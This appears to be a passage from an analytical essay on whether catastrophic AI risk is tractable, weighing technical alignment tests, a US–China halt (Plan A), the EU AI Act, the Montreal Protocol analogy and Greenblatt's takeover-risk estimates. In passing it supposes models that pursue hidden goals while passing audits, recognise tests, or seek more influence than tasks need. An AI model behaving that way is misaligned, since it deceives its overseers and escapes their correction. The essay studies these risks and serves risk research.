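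MIRI is far more pessimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue that developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over. The methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to take over, because nobody would be left to correct a failure. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but often can't repair after launch.

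Engineers launch many probes successfully, but some have failed because of simple mistakes, even though engineers understand the physics of spaceflight much better than anyone understands the inside of a trained model. The comparison is therefore a good reason to worry about the first attempt, though it can't show that it is bound to fail.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a similar divide in views of Anthropic. People who think the problem is hard but that Anthropic's approach could solve it view the company favorably. Those who think the problem is much harder than that see a grim outlook whichever developer is ahead.

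Better scores on familiar tests won't settle whether alignment is tractable, because optimists and pessimists both expect them. Suppose an optimist is 80% sure that alignment is tractable and a pessimist is 10% sure. If the next model has a 90% chance of scoring better when alignment is tractable and a 75% chance when it isn't, an improvement should raise the optimist's confidence only to about 83% and the pessimist's to about 12%.

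A harder test would do more. Researchers could fix a method in advance and apply it unchanged to a much stronger model, in which an independent team had planted flaws. They would also check that the result didn't depend on the model's recognising a test. Suppose the method has a 60% chance of passing if alignment is tractable and 5% if it isn't:

| | Optimist's belief that alignment is tractable | Pessimist's belief |
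|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 80% | 10% |
| After better scores on familiar tests | 83% | 12% |
| After passing the harder test | 98% | 57% |
| After failing the harder test | 63% | 4% |

Someone who accepts the argument from the space probe would reject the 5%. If the stronger model still isn't capable of taking over, they might give the method a 40% chance of passing even if it would fail later. Passing would then raise the pessimist's belief only from 10% to 14%.

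People who hold this view could make it easier to test by predicting which methods will stop working, and at what level of capability, before any AI system can take over. If those methods kept working well past that level, the pessimists would have a reason to change their minds. Optimists could also say in advance what would count against their view. The strongest evidence against Leike's optimism would probably be the discovery that a widely used model had pursued a hidden goal for months while passing every audit. Hubinger's worry would become more serious if longer training on real-world tasks made models seek more influence than the tasks required, and less serious if several generations of such training didn't.

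Even a method that passed all these tests would lower the risk only if developers adopted it and didn't offset its benefit by releasing more dangerous systems.

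## Evidence on laws, agreements and expert forecasts

People could choose not to build AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe, whereas they have no choice about whether a volcano exists. This remedy needs no scientific breakthrough, so its tractability depends on whether companies and governments can agree on it and enforce it.

### A halt and its critics

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. People could still use today's AI. Because the two countries don't trust each other, each would need ways to check that the other was complying.

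A halt would work even if alignment is impossible, which is its main advantage over technical research. It would also work if today's safety tests are misleading, because nobody would be relying on them. But Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan argued in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that attempts to keep dangerous AI out of people's hands are brittle and costly. They compared these attempts with the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which has taken an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military action. That effort was partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. In their view, AI has no such physical bottleneck, since the main techniques are well known and rival states can match the best models within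 months. They would rather governments invest in resilience, by spreading defences across society so that attackers can do less damage.

This argument is mainly about misuse, where it is strongest. Once a powerful model exists, others can steal or imitate it. A halt would act earlier, before anyone had trained the model, and training the most capable models still takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. Hamamoto (2026) notes in *What Is AI 2040?* that a single Dutch company makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. So there seems to be a bottleneck for building the first dangerous system, even if there isn't one for copying it. By contrast, resilience could limit the harm from a terrorist with a pathogen, but it would probably do little against a superintelligence that nobody could control.

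It also isn't obvious that governments will pay for resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that governments have been reluctant to. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences. This measure is fairly cheap, and the US government's own AI plan mentioned it, but *The current bottleneck is political will* (2026), a post by the head of a think tank that briefs policymakers on AI risk, points out that screening still isn't mandatory.

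A halt could also do harm. It would delay new medicines, and Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* adds that the risk of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would keep building up while people waited for AI that might help prevent them. If the halt collapsed after factories had spent years making more chips, the race could resume faster than before.

### Four tests for a policy

A law or treaty lowers the risk of catastrophe only if it changes what developers do. Four kinds of evidence would show that a policy is tractable:

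1. Adoption. Enough governments or companies accept the policy to cover most of the risk. A treaty signed by every country except the two that lead in AI would achieve little.
2. Compliance. They obey it even when this costs them something, such as a delayed product.
3. Verifiability. Outsiders can detect a violation early enough to respond.
4. A measured change in behaviour. Developers do something they wouldn't have done otherwise, such as withholding a dangerous model.

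The fourth matters most, because a company can fully comply with a rule that requires only what it was already doing. Researchers could measure the change by comparing companies before and after a rule takes effect, or by comparing companies the rule covers with those it doesn't, much as economists did with seat-belt laws.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, but many of its duties start later. The duties for "high-risk" systems, meaning AI used for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. In July 2026 an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

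The postponement makes little difference to the risk of AI catastrophe, because these duties mostly deal with harms such as discrimination and unsafe products. But a similar delay to a law against catastrophic risks could matter much more. If dangerous systems were equally likely to arrive in any month of the next ten years, a law that started 16 months late would miss about 13% of the danger. If they were equally likely to arrive in any month of the next three years, it would miss about 44%.

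Other parts of the Act are relevant to catastrophic risks. Since August 2025, they have required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026. Adoption of these rules is fairly broad. They cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, and although Meta refused, most of the leading US developers signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply and lists loss of control among the risks.

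There is less evidence of compliance. According to *The current bottleneck is political will*, most companies still don't report incidents, and the Commission is very cautious about using its enforcement powers. To verify compliance, the Commission can demand documents and test models itself, but it depends heavily on what companies choose to record.

It is too early to measure a change in companies' behaviour, but the organisation SaferAI provides a baseline by rating how well AI companies manage risk. Its highest score is 35%, for Anthropic. *The current bottleneck is political will* reports that a company that adopted every best practice of its competitors would score 59%, so companies could improve a lot without any new research. If scores rose after August 2026, and rose more among companies that sell in Europe than among those that don't, the law would probably be part of the reason.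 Even then, better scores for managing risk would be only indirect evidence that the risk had fallen.

### The United States

The Act applies to models that companies offer in Europe, so it may do little about a dangerous system that a US company uses only internally. US policy matters more for such systems.

In mid-2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI that introduced a 30-day review period. Shortly beforehand, Kapoor and Narayanan had described the rumoured order as based on companies' voluntary commitments to have their models evaluated before release. *The current bottleneck is political will* calls the order's provisions fragile and criticises them for not covering biological weapons or loss of control. Hashim, in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, expected a more ambitious federal bill to fail, because House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a victory before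 the midterm elections and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too. In November, according to Bloomberg, Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposed robust regulation of AI.

Support is growing from a low level. By the think tank head's count, 40 current members of Congress, about 7%, have publicly discussed loss of control or AI that matches human abilities, up from a handful in early 2023. Discussing a risk is also a much smaller step than voting for a costly law.

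Some of the people building AI have asked for help in slowing down. IFP, a US think tank, reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The signatories include the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of several companies, according to Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. Signing required little of the companies, since the signatories asked for the tools to slow down and the letter didn't commit anyone to using them. A company's support for a binding rule that delayed its own next model would be stronger evidence.

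### An agreement with China

The most detailed proposal for using such tools is Plan A in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. The plan begins in 2029, when the United States and China declare their chips, pause new training and admit each other's inspectors. Research then resumes slowly and in public. Developers stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts, use them to work on alignment, and don't move on to superintelligence until 2040.

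Plan A's best feature is that compliance can be verified. Most AI chips are in data centres too large to hide easily, and sales records would lead inspectors to most of the others. By the project's estimate, the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. *Introducing Plan A* calculates that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the remaining 1.5%. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, though engineers would need a year or two to get it ready.

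This evidence is about chips, and a much more efficient algorithm could make chips a poor guide to what someone can build. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wants governments to restrict the spread of ideas for such algorithms as well. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, replies that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Another participant points out that if only the two governments knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out.

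Adoption is Plan A's weakest point. Its authors' estimates of the chance that it happens range from 3% to 15%. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a plan can't be shown to work under pressure if it assumes the political change it depends on. This is a fair criticism of the scenario as a forecast, but its authors present it as a recommendation. Ryan Greenblatt, one of them, argues that even a partial or badly executed version would help. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes him as saying that the plan "isn't likely to happen" but is still worth pushing for.

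An agreement also has to last. Friedman reports that the authors see a roughly 48% chance that Plan A would collapse or be seriously damaged within ten years. *Introducing Plan A* gives two precedents from arms control. The START treaties limited US and Russian nuclear weapons for decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 45% without an agreement, 10% with one that holds and 60% with one that collapses. If the chance of collapse is 48%, signing the agreement lowers the risk to 34%, a fall of 11 percentage points, compared with 35 if the agreement were certain to hold. The 60% is the most doubtful figure because it assumes that a faster race is more dangerous. *Plan A by AI 2040* questions this assumption, since researchers would have learned more about alignment by the time the agreement collapsed.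 With the other figures unchanged, the agreement would lower the risk overall unless the risk after a collapse exceeded about 83%.

MIRI's Nate Soares doubts that Plan A would work even if it lasted, because people working with AI systems on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. Soares would prefer a full shutdown, but thinks that attempting Plan A might reveal enough danger to persuade leaders to switch to one. The AI Futures Project takes a shutdown seriously, but expects that even a well-run one might collapse within a decade or so, with less progress on alignment than under Plan A. The choice between Plan A and a shutdown depends largely on how hard alignment is and how long a US–China deal would last.

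Nobody can measure how an unsigned agreement changes behaviour, but governments could try parts of it before signing. According to Hamamoto, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that the leading companies use about half their computing power for AI research, and suggested cutting this to roughly 10%. An auditor could measure that share before and after a US rule took effect. The project argues that such a rule would also slow Chinese developers, because they learn from US models, although other competitors might offset some of the benefit by speeding up.

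### The Montreal Protocol

Governments have agreed to give up a profitable technology before. In the 1970s scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 researchers reported a large hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol and promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They soon strengthened the agreement to a near-total ban.

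The protocol passes all four tests. Every country eventually joined, and they have phased out about 99% of the substances it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by around 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

This was easier partly because relatively few companies made CFCs, and one of them, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. Similarly, few companies can train the most capable AI models, and fewer still can make the chips. But unlike a CFC factory, a trained model can be copied onto a hard drive.

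Manufacturers also had substitutes for CFCs, or could develop them. A refrigerator without CFCs still keeps food cold, so customers gave up very little. Existing AI models could substitute for more powerful ones in some uses, and narrower systems could still help to discover drugs. But neither could replace what companies and governments mainly want from superintelligence, which is the ability to do things that no existing system can.

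Scientists could also measure the results. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for about five years, although countries reported almost no production. Air samples from South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Scientists could detect the cheating without inspecting factories because the gas was in the air. Inspectors could check declared AI data centres, but a secret algorithm leaves no similar physical trace. Nobody can observe the probability of an AI takeover falling the way scientists can observe the ozone layer recovering.

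The United States' own interest in cutting CFCs may have mattered as much as these conditions. Estimates by the US Environmental Protection Agency implied that the cuts would be worth the cost to the country even if no other country joined. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to sign. An AI agreement could copy the trade rule by limiting chip sales to members. Making it attractive for a country to act alone would be harder, because if only one country stopped developing AI, it would bear the losses while its rivals caught up or moved ahead.

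Of the protocol's conditions, the small number of producers applies best to AI, monitoring applies partly, and the supply of substitutes hardly applies at all. The protocol shows that competing countries can agree to restrict an industry and sustain the agreement for decades, although one success isn't enough to estimate how often treaties work.

### How much safer would political will make us?

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates the risk of an AI takeover at five levels of political will. The table combines these estimates with the probability of each scenario, as listed by Charbel Raphael, a critic of the framework. Greenblatt's lettered plans don't exactly match those in *AI 2040*.

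| Plan | Effort to reduce the risk | Chance of this scenario | Takeover risk in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A strong international agreement allows about ten years of safety work | 5% | 7% |
| B | The US government secures one to three years | 10% | 13% |
| C | The leading company uses its lead of two to nine months | 25% | 20% |
| D | A small team inside a company works with limited computing power | 45% | 45% |
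| E | Almost nobody makes an effort | 15% | 75% |

Multiplying each risk by the chance of its scenario and adding the results gives an overall takeover risk of about 38%.

The steps at the bottom of the table lower the risk most. Going from Plan E to Plan D lowers it by 30 percentage points, and from D to C by another 25. The last two steps, which need a government and then a treaty, lower it by only 7 and 6 points. Plan D also accounts for more than half of the overall risk, because it is both likely and dangerous. Removing a tenth of the risk within Plan D would lower the total by about 2 points, while removing all of it within Plan A would lower it by only 0.35 points. These figures support Greenblatt's conclusion that people should focus mainly on Plans C and D, where AI companies' staff and leaders matter most.

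Raphael objects that Plan B underestimates competition from China, which might prevent the United States from having a lead of one to three years. Raphael asked the AI model Claude to account for this, and it raised the estimated risk under Plan B from 13% to about 27%. A language model's guess is weak evidence. The change would also add only 1.4 percentage points to the overall risk, because Plan B is unlikely.

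Greenblatt's own figures have changed more than that. By July 2026 the risk estimate for Plan A had risen from 7% to about 19%, while the estimate for Plan D was still about 45%, so the gap had shrunk from 38 points to 26 in less than a year. *The current bottleneck is political will* explains that the original 38-point reduction required a near-ideal version of Plan A. Hamamoto reports that Greenblatt gives about 20% for *AI 2040*'s Plan C, in which the leading company gives up part of its lead to work on safety. If that figure is comparable to the 19%, nearly all the benefit comes before any treaty, but the two figures may assume different standards of execution.

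Greenblatt's co-authors are more pessimistic about racing ahead. Their estimates of the takeover risk under Plan D go as high as 90%, from Kokotajlo, while everyone's estimate for Plan A falls between 19% and 30%. Choosing Plan A over Plan D therefore lowers the risk by 26 percentage points in Greenblatt's estimate and by at least 60 in Kokotajlo's. Eli Lifland, who wrote the comparison, is confident that Plan A is much safer than the alternatives but not in the precise numbers. The forecasters work closely together and share many assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be.

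### What experts think would work

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 measures for reducing large-scale risks from AI. The experts worked in fields including AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks. They considered many of the measures both effective and technically feasible, and emphasised outside scrutiny, testing for dangers in advance, and transparency.

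The survey by Uuk and colleagues is useful for drawing up a list of measures to try. However, it collected opinions about effectiveness, and many of the risks it covered fall far short of catastrophe. Even if a measure is technically feasible, a company may not accept the cost, or a parliament may not pass the law. The survey also predates today's most capable systems, so some answers may be out of date.

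*The current bottleneck is political will* quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris as saying that there is now a list of about 40 measures, none of which seems very hard, that would probably remove much of the risk from misalignment. But Shlegeris has become much more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or appetite for. If that is right, persuading companies to adopt known measures may be worth more than discovering new ones. The post draws the same conclusion and argues that more people should work on persuasion, though its author runs an organisation that does this work and says readers should discount the argument accordingly.

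### From a gap to an effect

Even if Greenblatt's estimates are exactly right and the takeover risk is 26 points lower under Plan A than under Plan D, a donor can't guarantee Plan A, only make it more likely. Suppose a $100 million campaign raises Plan A's probability from 5% to 5.1% and lowers Plan D's by the same amount. The campaign reduces the risk by 0.1% of 26 points, or 0.026 points. If the same money could instead make Plan C one percentage point more likely and Plan D one point less likely, it would reduce the risk by 0.25 points, almost ten times as much, even though the gap in risk between Plans C and D is slightly smaller.

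The gap may also reflect other differences between the scenarios. In the Coronary Drug Project, a US trial of heart drugs, 15% of the men who took most of their placebo pills died within five years, compared with 28% of those who took fewer. Since the pills contained no drug, the men who took them reliably were probably healthier or more careful in other ways.

Countries that sign an AI treaty may likewise differ from countries that don't. They may be able to sign because AI is advancing slowly enough for diplomats to keep up, in which case the risk would be lower even without the treaty. Or they may sign because a terrible accident has shown that AI is more dangerous than people thought, in which case the difference in risk with and without a treaty understates the treaty's benefit. The Forecasting Research Institute's separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress have the same problem.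 A law that slowed AI down wouldn't necessarily reduce the risk by the difference between the two estimates, because whatever makes progress slow in the slow scenario might also make the systems safer.

Lifland's comparison partly avoids this by assuming that the US government attempts each plan from early 2029, which is closer to asking what a decision would cause. Forecasters could go further by estimating the risk if a bill passes by one vote and if the same bill fails by one vote. The two worlds would be almost identical until the vote, so most of the difference between the estimates would be the effect of the law.

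Nobody could check those estimates directly, but forecasters could also predict what companies would do within a year of each possible result of the vote, such as how many incidents they would report or how much computing power they would use for safety. After the vote, anyone could check the predictions for the result that occurred, and forecasters who did well on many such votes would have earned some trust in their estimates about catastrophe.
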